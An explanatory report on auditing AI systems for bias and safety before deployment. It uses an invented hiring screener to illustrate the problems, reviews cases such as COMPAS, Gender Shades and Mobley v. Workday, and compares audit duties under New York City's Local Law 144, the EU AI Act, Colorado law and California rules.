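# Auditing AI Systems for Bias and Safety Before Deployment

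## What a pre-deployment audit is and what it checks

A pre-deployment audit is a documented examination of an AI system against stated criteria, completed before anyone releases the system or uses it on people. The criteria may concern unfair treatment, dangerous behaviour or both. Auditing is much older than AI, and Mökander (2023) argued in *Auditing of AI* that AI auditors have much to learn from financial accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences.

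*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit generally as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far it meets a set of criteria. Comparing the evidence with the criteria produces findings, which support a conclusion. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission, adds that the requirements are set before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Setting them first also keeps the auditor from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, which would allow almost any system to pass.

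### How an AI system reaches a decision

The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. An invented hiring screener shows the steps. A software company builds the screener and is its developer. An employer uses it to choose whom to interview and is its deployer. (The AI Act's term for a developer that puts a system on the market under its own name is "provider".)

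Each application supplies the model's inputs, which are qualifications, years of experience and previous job titles. The model is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, software adjusts those numbers on past examples, called the training data, until the formula's output matches the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. For the screener, the examples are old applications, and the outcome is whether the employer hired the person. The trained model then scores each new application. The employer sets a threshold, interviews applicants who score at or above it, and rejects the rest.

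In a trial before launch, the screener scores 200 men and 200 women, and selects 100 of the men and 80 of the women. A bias audit starts from results like these, though they are not enough to determine why fewer women got through or whether the gap would matter to a court.

Each step can go wrong separately. Raising the threshold changes who gets an interview without changing the model, so an auditor who examines only the model can miss a fault in the system. The people around the system matter too, because a recruiter may have the power to overrule the screener and never use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this kind of operator, who treats the machine's rejection as final, as a source of bias.

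### How bias enters

Sex and race are protected attributes, which means the law forbids discrimination based on them. The screener can disadvantage women even if its developer does not include applicants' sex in the input.

Bias can enter a model through its training data. If managers passed over good female applicants for years, a model trained on the old files learns that pattern. This is historical bias, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives as its example a hiring tool that Amazon had abandoned by the time the case made headlines in 2018. Even perfectly accurate data can contain historical bias, so correcting errors does not help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a case where a variable that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic, but in principle should not. An auditor can measure the dependence, but calling it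 bias requires a judgment about how the world ought to be. Data can also misrepresent the population. If the old files include very few women, for instance, the model may learn spurious links between sex and the qualities the employer wants.

Bias can also enter through the choice of target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. Personnel files don't record whether an applicant would have been good at a job, so the developer of a hiring model has to pick something on record instead, such as a manager's rating or whether the person was hired. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the distortions from such choices specification bias, and points out that some targets, such as "creditworthiness", are concepts that the designers themselves create. Suresh and Guttag (2019) list other stand-ins in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*: arrests for crime, a diagnosis for an illness,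 and a grade average for a student's success. A stand-in causes harm when it is more accurate for one group than for another. If doctors miss a condition more often in women, a model that predicts diagnoses will underestimate how many women are ill.

Ordinary validation does not catch a poorly chosen target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses the use of a patient's cost of care as a measure of medical need. A developer who makes this choice will check whether the model predicts cost, and it may do so very well. An auditor therefore cannot treat high accuracy as evidence that the target is suitable.

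An audit also checks for proxies, which are inputs that correlate with a protected attribute. Deleting race from the inputs may not prevent racial bias because, as *Bias in Machine Learning* explains, the model can use other features that correlate strongly with race. In the screener, a career break, part-time work or the name of a women's college could be a proxy for sex. So even if a developer correctly says that the system does not use sex as an input, its outcomes may still differ unfairly between men and women. To check the outcomes, the auditor needs to know or estimate each applicant's sex, which the developer may have deliberately not collected.

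Bias can also come from the judgements of people who label training examples, or from compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, which can reduce accuracy for minorities in particular.

### Practices that resemble an audit

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its faults), evaluation and assurance interchangeably. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) deliberately uses "assurance" because "audit" suggests something retrospective and punitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes four terms. Evaluation measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Assessment covers both, and an audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence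 to assure others that a claim is accurate or that a system meets a standard.

An audit may therefore include internal testing. If the developer's engineers measure how often the screener agrees with experienced recruiters, that measurement becomes part of an audit once someone compares it with a criterion set beforehand and documents the result. That person can work for the developer, although ISO asks internal auditors to be independent of the function they examine wherever practicable.

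An impact assessment is a broader examination of what a system might do to the people it affects. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes it from an external audit because proposals for impact assessments usually have the organisation assess itself, and because an effective external audit must end in an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that others can act on. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one kind of impact assessment that looks for potential harms before launch and another that studies actual effects afterwards. EU law requires certain deployers, including public authorities that use high-risk systems, to carry out an impact assessment before use, according to the commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

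ISO/IEC defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, including testing, inspection and certification. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure for demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's own requirements. Completing that procedure for the screener shows that it meets those requirements, but the assessment doesn't cover harms outside them.

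Certification is a statement by a third party that the requirements are met. A developer that issues the same statement about its own product makes what ISO/IEC calls a declaration. An audit can lead to certification or to nothing of the kind, since the auditor may find that the system fails. (In formal verification the word "certificate" has a different sense, a checkable record that a property holds.)

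Monitoring begins after a pre-deployment audit ends, and under the AI Act it means that providers collect and review experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs correcting. Brundage and colleagues warned that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse when an assumption fails. Bogen similarly worried that measurements of a model before deployment are often only loosely related to what happens once people are using it.

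Little of the research described as auditing would meet the ISO definition, judging by *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems. Most of these audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Over 66% were concepts or proposals, so the figures are a better guide to the literature than to commercial practice. Still, anyone who hears that a system "has had an audit" should ask which criteria the auditor used.

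### First, second and third parties

Who carried out the audit also matters. ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. The developer's own staff, or people acting on its behalf, carry out a first-party audit. A customer carries out a second-party audit, as the employer would by examining the screener before buying it. A third-party auditor is independent of the developer and, as ISO/IEC specifies, has no interest in the system as a user.

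Researchers disagree about what AI auditing terms mean, mostly over how to treat contracts and pay. Suppose the screener's developer hires a consultancy. ISO/IEC counts the work as first-party if the developer controls it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) would count the consultancy as a second party, because it reserves "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the target. *AI auditing* (Birhane et al., 2024) calls any auditor with such a contract internal, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an independent party that the organisation hires. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) notes that some people would call the consultancy's work a third-party audit, while others would deny it was external oversight at all because the developer pays for it.

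This has already caused a public dispute over a hiring product. The academics Wilson and Mislove, working as contractors, examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested its system on deliberately biased data. Their study passed peer review, but pymetrics had funded it and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. When the company advertised a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter, as Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount. Buyers would have learned more from knowing who paid for the study, who chose its questions and who could stop its publication than they did from the label.

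Independent auditors get less access than first-party auditors, who work for the organization being audited. First-party auditors can usually see the code and data and are well placed to get problems fixed, but their employers seldom publish what they find. Auditors with no formal tie to the organization choose their own questions, but Birhane and colleagues found that they typically struggle to get the information for a thorough investigation and may face retaliation afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have secure access to non-public information, though they concede that the most demanding versions of this are not yet feasible.

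### The bias question and the safety question

A bias audit checks whether the system treats some groups worse than others. For the screener, an auditor compares women's results with men's. A safety audit checks whether the system can do serious harm, which requires no comparison group. A chatbot that helps every user equally well with a cyberattack is dangerous even though it shows no disparity between groups. The screener, by contrast, could unfairly reject women for years without endangering anyone's life.

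Brundage and colleagues divide the risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, into four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Some of these risks also apply to less capable systems. For example, a thief who copies the screener's files has the personal details of every applicant.

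Bias and safety require different tests, but the same institutions have come to handle both, mainly because the underlying difficulty is the same. The developer knows most about the system and profits from releasing it, while the people who bear the consequences can see very little. Brundage and colleagues make this argument for outside safety auditors, and it applies equally to discrimination. Legislators have also joined the two subjects. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers both a death and a breach of the duties that protect fundamental rights, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) observes that the Act contains requirements for technical, legal and ethical audits, which an auditor can combine in one exercise. Another reason to treat bias and safety together is that one general-purpose model may underlie both a hiring screener and a tool that writes software.

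One institution may not have the skills to audit for both bias and safety. Auditors can look for unlawful discrimination by feeding a system varied inputs and comparing the outputs. Brundage and colleagues envisage audits of frontier developers that also cover security practices, governance records and interviews with staff, and they suggest that auditors form consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise. Bias and safety are both hard to assess. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that policymakers, industry leaders and advocates now call for outside assessment, yet evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends remain notoriously hard to build.

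### Three kinds of evidence

Documents record how the developer built and tested the system. *Impact Matters!* (2026) draws on two standard forms: the model card, which describes a model, and the datasheet, which describes a dataset. Statistical tests measure what the system does on a sample of cases, as in the trial with 400 applicants, and support an estimate of what it will do on others. Formal proofs establish that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For instance, a proof could show that changing an applicant's recorded sex and nothing else never changes the screener's decision. Vidal and Ferry (2026) survey such proofs in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*.

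## Why reports of biased systems led to calls for audits before use

Calls for audits before use grew out of a few cases in which the public learned, usually late, that a system treated some groups worse than others. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) say in *OATH* that such reports started much of the research on fairness in machine learning, and that European and US regulators have since called for fairness audits. One of their examples is a 2016 investigation of a score that American courts were using on criminal defendants.

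### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, a product of Northpointe (now equivant), estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is based on 137 questions, which the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race, though one is about whether either parent was ever in jail or prison.

Courts and probation offices adopted the COMPAS risk score first and tested it later, if at all. New York State began a pilot in 2001 and had extended it to every probation department outside New York City by 2010, but did not publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012. That evaluation found the tool 71% accurate and did not examine race. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that made COMPAS famous, describes the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and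 some tools. Under his plea deal, the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. Zilly first heard of the score at the hearing where the judge looked at his scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

The reporters could not see the formula, so they analyzed the scores it produced. Using Florida's strong open-records laws, they obtained scores from the Broward County sheriff for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial scores, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives counts for 7,214 defendants, treating any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

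| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk score, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the score's errors. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score, and white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, and the company's defence was that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for either race. Both sets of figures are correct. Because the rearrest rates differed (51% for Black defendants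 and 39% for white defendants), no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides' definitions of fairness.

The company also accused the reporters of ignoring that difference in rearrest rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that its analysis had accounted for the difference. After adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, ProPublica still found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score. An academic critique, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that the whole report was based on faulty statistics. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data. The mistake inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which the accusation depended. The gap in error rates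 therefore remains after the correction, as does the dispute over whether to call it bias.

The order of events mattered more to the history of auditing than the definitions did. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 risk tools and found that most had undergone only one or two validity studies, often by the people who built them. Desmarais found no substantial body of US research on racial bias in the scores. Northpointe's own 2009 study compared accuracy for black and white men (67% and 69%) but did no other analysis by race. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which tests COMPAS on Hispanic defendants using ProPublica's data, describes experts' calls for independent third-party audits of such tools. An auditor could have used old case files to build a table like the one above before any judge saw a score.

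### Face analysis, health care and childcare benefits

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported a similar problem in products already on sale. They tested three programs, from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. On 1,270 photographs of members of parliament, overall accuracy was roughly 88% to 94%, which would not have alarmed many customers. But when Buolamwini and Gebru broke the results down by sex and skin tone together, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

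The researchers had needed no inside access, so each company could have run the same test before selling its product. Publicity pushed the companies to act. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

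The health-care case involved a score that used the cost of care as a measure of medical need, the poorly chosen target described in the previous section. A hospital was using this commercial score to pick patients for a programme of extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the scores with patients' actual health. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers had both the scores and full medical records, which most outsiders lack, and patients whom the programme passed over had no reason to suspect that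 a score existed. The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a fix.

In the Netherlands the damage was much worse. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check, and non-Dutch nationality raised the risk score. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded ruinous repayments from them. Some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament worked for years to expose the affair. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The model was only part of the cause. The authority had also read the law as requiring parents to repay everything for a small mistake, and an audit of the model alone would have left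 that rule in place.

### A fault that Amazon found itself, and a complaint that failed

Amazon's recruiting tool is the exception among the early cases because the company's own staff found the fault. Amazon had trained the model on a decade of its hiring data, most of it from men. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, the model counted signs that an applicant was a woman, such as an all-women college on the CV, against that applicant. Reuters broke the story in October 2018, citing anonymous insiders, and reported that Amazon had noticed the problem by 2015. Engineers made the model ignore particular terms but could not be sure it would not use others to discriminate, and the company eventually disbanded the team. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked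 at its recommendations. The case is decent evidence that internal testing can work, but little of that testing reaches the public, which learned of this problem three years later through a leak.

Investigators do not confirm every accusation of bias. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns. Others told similar stories, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation. It analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their finances can have different credit records, and the law let the bank take those into account. The department did criticise the poor customer service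 and lack of transparency that had contributed to the suspicion.

A news report of this kind is an allegation, and comparing one husband with one wife cannot establish a pattern across thousands of applicants. Even so, three years after the regulator cleared the bank, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) still cites a 2019 news report on the card, along with reports by ProPublica and Reuters, as a source of serious concern about fairness.

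### Mobley v. Workday

Recent cases have focused less on exposing a system and more on who is responsible for it. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its automated underwriting. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair outcomes, and that one input, the default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

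The largest pending case concerns a hiring screener much like the invented one in this report. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, which includes tools for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used those tools, and says they all rejected him. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. Mobley's CV names Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have been a proxy for race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, but Workday disputes this.

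Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. In July 2024, the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, and a plaintiff need not prove intent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates.

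In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. According to People Matters, the judge replied that a group of that size would reflect how many people Workday was plausibly accused of discriminating against. In June and July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court let the California-law claims proceed and refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability.

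Workday responded on November 10, 2026, with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company opposes the classes and asks the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. The company adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

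These are one side's arguments, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The comparison between employers is also weaker than it looks. Applicants who are rejected or hear nothing cannot tell whether software was involved, so their stories about both sets of employers would likely be the same whether or not the tools are biased.

### Why outsiders found the harm, and why they found it late

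The invented screener shows why the people affected by a biased system rarely notice the bias. It rejects 120 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, but each rejected woman knows only about her own rejection. Seeing the gap requires results for both groups. ProPublica could make that comparison because of a Florida records law, and Obermeyer's team could because it had a hospital's files. Apart from Amazon's engineers, the people who established a disparity in these cases worked outside the company that built the system and examined it when it was already on sale or in use.

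Well-known cases of biased systems overstate how often developers miss faults, because a developer that catches and fixes a fault in testing seldom publicizes it. Amsterdam's decision to drop a welfare-fraud model after a pilot is one of the few publicly known examples of a fault caught in testing. Still, the well-known cases show that serious disparities can persist for years in widely used systems, and that some simple comparisons would have exposed them.

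### The argument for checking first

The ethical argument for auditing before use concerns who bears the risk. A defendant or job applicant usually did not choose the system and gains little from its early release, while the developer profits from it and could test it. Some of the harm, such as a year in prison, cannot be undone. Danielle Citron, a law professor whom ProPublica quoted in its reply to Northpointe, also appealed to due process, which exists to prevent false accusations. She found it mind-boggling that anyone would accept a score that was wrong 40% of the time and whose errors fell mainly on a subordinated group.

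The case for auditing hiring software before use is stronger when many employers share it, because a fault can affect the same person's applications to several of them, while a prejudiced recruiter affects applicants to only one. The Workday plaintiffs, citing testimony from one of the company's witnesses, say that its recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024.

Supporters of these tools reply that the alternative, human judgement, is also prejudiced, and that delay also harms people. Their favourite example is Virginia, where judges who used a risk tool sent nearly half of nonviolent offenders to alternatives to prison in 2014, and growth in the state's prison population slowed from 31% in the decade before 2005 to 5% afterwards. These outcomes followed the state's adoption of the tool, but the figures don't show that the tool caused them. Still, the objection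 is a good argument against any audit that demands perfection. It gives an auditor good reason to measure how the existing process treats each group and compare the system with that, but it doesn't justify skipping the measurement.

### The case for liability and monitoring

Another school of thought would let developers release systems and hold them liable for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell explained when liability works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It works well when those running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does, and it saves money because the legal system acts only after harm occurs. It works badly when injured people are unlikely to sue or when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay.

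AI developers usually know more than regulators about their own products. Using a system also reveals things that no earlier test can. ProPublica needed two years of arrest records to count the errors in COMPAS scores. Workday says each customer switches on and configures its features separately, so testing one configuration may be of little help in judging another. The threat of a lawsuit can also lead companies to audit their systems when no law requires it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told companies that the Workday ruling underscored the need to audit their hiring tools.

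Shavell's conditions under which liability fails fit these cases well. People who can't see a disparity don't sue over it. Mobley did sue, and nearly four years later the parties are still arguing over whether the software scored the people who joined the case. The legal basis for such suits is also unsettled. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the law on disparate impact as fractured after a presidential order in April 2025 directed federal agencies away from the theory. If a frontier model helps someone cause a disaster, the damage could exceed any developer's assets.

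A duty to keep records would help a good deal with Mobley's problem of missing records, and a defender of liability could argue that it would solve the problem without any audit. But someone would have to decide before launch which records to keep, including ages that the employer may prefer not to collect, and check that the system keeps them. Liability would then depend on some of the work that a pre-deployment audit does.

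### Audit washing

Supporters of auditing worry most that a weak audit may be worse than none. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this "audit washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). Just as greenwashing makes a company look cleaner than it is, audit washing uses an inadequate audit to make a system look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. Buyers may stop asking questions once a system passes, and legislators may think that requiring an audit has dealt with bias and safety problems. Critics have raised this concern about New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools.

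An audit can mislead readers without containing a false statement. New York State's evaluation of COMPAS may have measured accuracy well, but it did not compare racial groups, so a reader who took it as general approval would have been misled. In June 2025, a month after the ruling on the age claim, Workday announced two third-party accreditations for its "commitment to developing AI responsibly and transparently" (Fortune, 2025). A company can deserve such an accreditation and still sell a tool that disadvantages older applicants, because measuring a company's commitment is different from measuring its tool's outcomes.

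Even an auditor who measures outcomes can be too lenient with a developer. Franzese and colleagues note that an auditor who can only query a system and observe its answers may find bias without finding its cause, which lets the company blame an "overlooked bug". Yadav and colleagues add that the result depends on the auditor's reference data and on trust in the auditor.

Defenders of auditing answer that these are faults of particular audits, and that law can require better ones. Publication matters, since the companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products after the paper reported their error rates. The defenders' answer is convincing only where someone other than the developer sets the criteria. A company that picks its own test, hires the tester and publishes the result only if it passes gives buyers little more than its word, which is roughly what courts had when they adopted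 COMPAS.

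## Audit duties for systems that decide about people

Laws requiring checks on systems that decide about people differ most in who does the checking and whether outsiders see the result. Of the five in the table, only New York City's requires companies to get an independent audit. The EU lets most developers assess their own systems, Colorado replaced its assessment duty before it applied, and California rewards testing but doesn't require it.

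| Law | Who must act | When | Who checks the system | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (2021) | Employers and employment agencies | In the year before use, then yearly | An independent auditor | A summary with selection rates and impact ratios | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly developers | Before sale or first use | Usually the developer | An entry in an EU database | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
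| Colorado, SB 24-205 (2024, replaced) | Developers and deployers | For each system deployed, then yearly | The deployer or a contractor | A general statement about the systems in use | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (2026) | Developers and deployers | Notice before use, explanation after an adverse decision | Nobody | A notice that the tool is in use | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to fix it |
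| California employment rules (2025) | Employers and their agents | No set time | Anyone, if the employer chooses to test | No test results | Ordinary liability for discrimination |

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bans employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit in the year before its use and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The law covers tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion.

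The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" decision-making. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law covers the invented hiring screener because the employer interviews everyone who scores at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. It would not cover the same software if the employer gave the score the same weight as a recruiter's rating. It also does not cover a tool that searches a CV database for people to invite, because they have not yet applied for a job.

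The duty falls on the employer, although a developer may commission an audit of its own tool and let customers rely on it. An auditor is not independent if it has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it also must not have an employment relationship with the employer or the developer, or a material financial interest in either. The rule has no provision on audit fees, and the city does not approve auditors, so the company whose tool is being audited can choose and pay the auditor. Some of the researchers discussed earlier would not call that a third-party audit.

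Although the audit must take place before the tool is used, it must normally rely on historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use on candidates. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' records, and if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city has not defined "statistically significant" or specified what test data must look like. The auditor of a brand-new tool therefore has to use test data without an official standard for it. Auditors may not guess applicants' sex or race from other information, and they must report how many people they left out because those details were missing.

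For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The screener selected 50% of the men and 40% of the women in its trial, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.80. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and rate. The city does not require results by age or disability, so an audit that did only what it requires would have missed the age discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday.

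The city says Local Law 144 requires no particular action from employers whose audit suggests a disparate impact, though they must still obey the ordinary laws against discrimination. One of the worked examples in the city's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women score above the median a third as often as the highest-scoring groups, an impact ratio of 0.33, which is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool.

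The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, and the rates and ratios. The employer must keep it online for six months after last using the tool. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting a different selection process, but does not have to grant the request.

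The Rules of the City of New York (2022) set the penalty at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so thirty days without an audit could cost $43,725. That is enough to worry a small firm but not a large bank. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, and few employers posted audits in the first months.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

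Most duties in the EU's AI Act fall on the developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include biometrics, education, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

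Software that filters job applications is on the Annex III list. A developer can avoid the duties by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The developer must then document its reasoning and register the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, under which this exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. The hiring screener uses personal data to evaluate each applicant, which is profiling, so its developer could not use the exemption.

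Before sale, the developer must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This comes closer to a pass mark than anything in New York's law, but the Act gives no number. An impact ratio of 0.80 would fail if the screener's developer had required at least 0.9, but pass if it had required 0.75. In the second case, a regulator who disagreed would have to argue that the threshold was inappropriate.

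The developer must also examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act permits the use of sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. The developer must state its assumptions about what the data measures. This duty would have required the developer of the hospital score described earlier to write down that it used the cost of care as a measure of medical need.

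Before sale, the developer must prepare technical documentation showing how the system meets the requirements, and must keep it available to regulators for ten years. Deployers get instructions that state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. The system's design must let a human overseer disregard or reverse its output.

The developer then completes the conformity assessment. For every use on the Annex III list except biometrics, it does so without any outside body, which makes the assessment a first-party audit in ISO's terms. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that the design and development process matches the documentation. It signs a declaration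 of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system.

Developers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official EU standards or common specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess the system. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator acts as the notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that the product law already requires, which in some cases also allows self-assessment.

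The EU would demand much more work on the hiring screener than New York does, but much less public disclosure. Nobody outside the company has to test it before launch, and applicants have no right to see its selection rates. The EU has stronger remedies after launch. Regulators can demand the documentation, and a developer that learns of a breach must fix, withdraw or recall the system. A substantial modification also triggers a new assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, after weighing how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

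### Why the EU postponed them

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

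According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards meant to show developers how to comply were late, as were the official guidance and the national enforcement authorities, and applying the duties on time would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the date. This is a reasonable complaint from a developer who must declare that a system is accurate and representative "enough" without a standard for either. It is less persuasive for duties that don't depend on a standard, such as testing before sale and recording the results.

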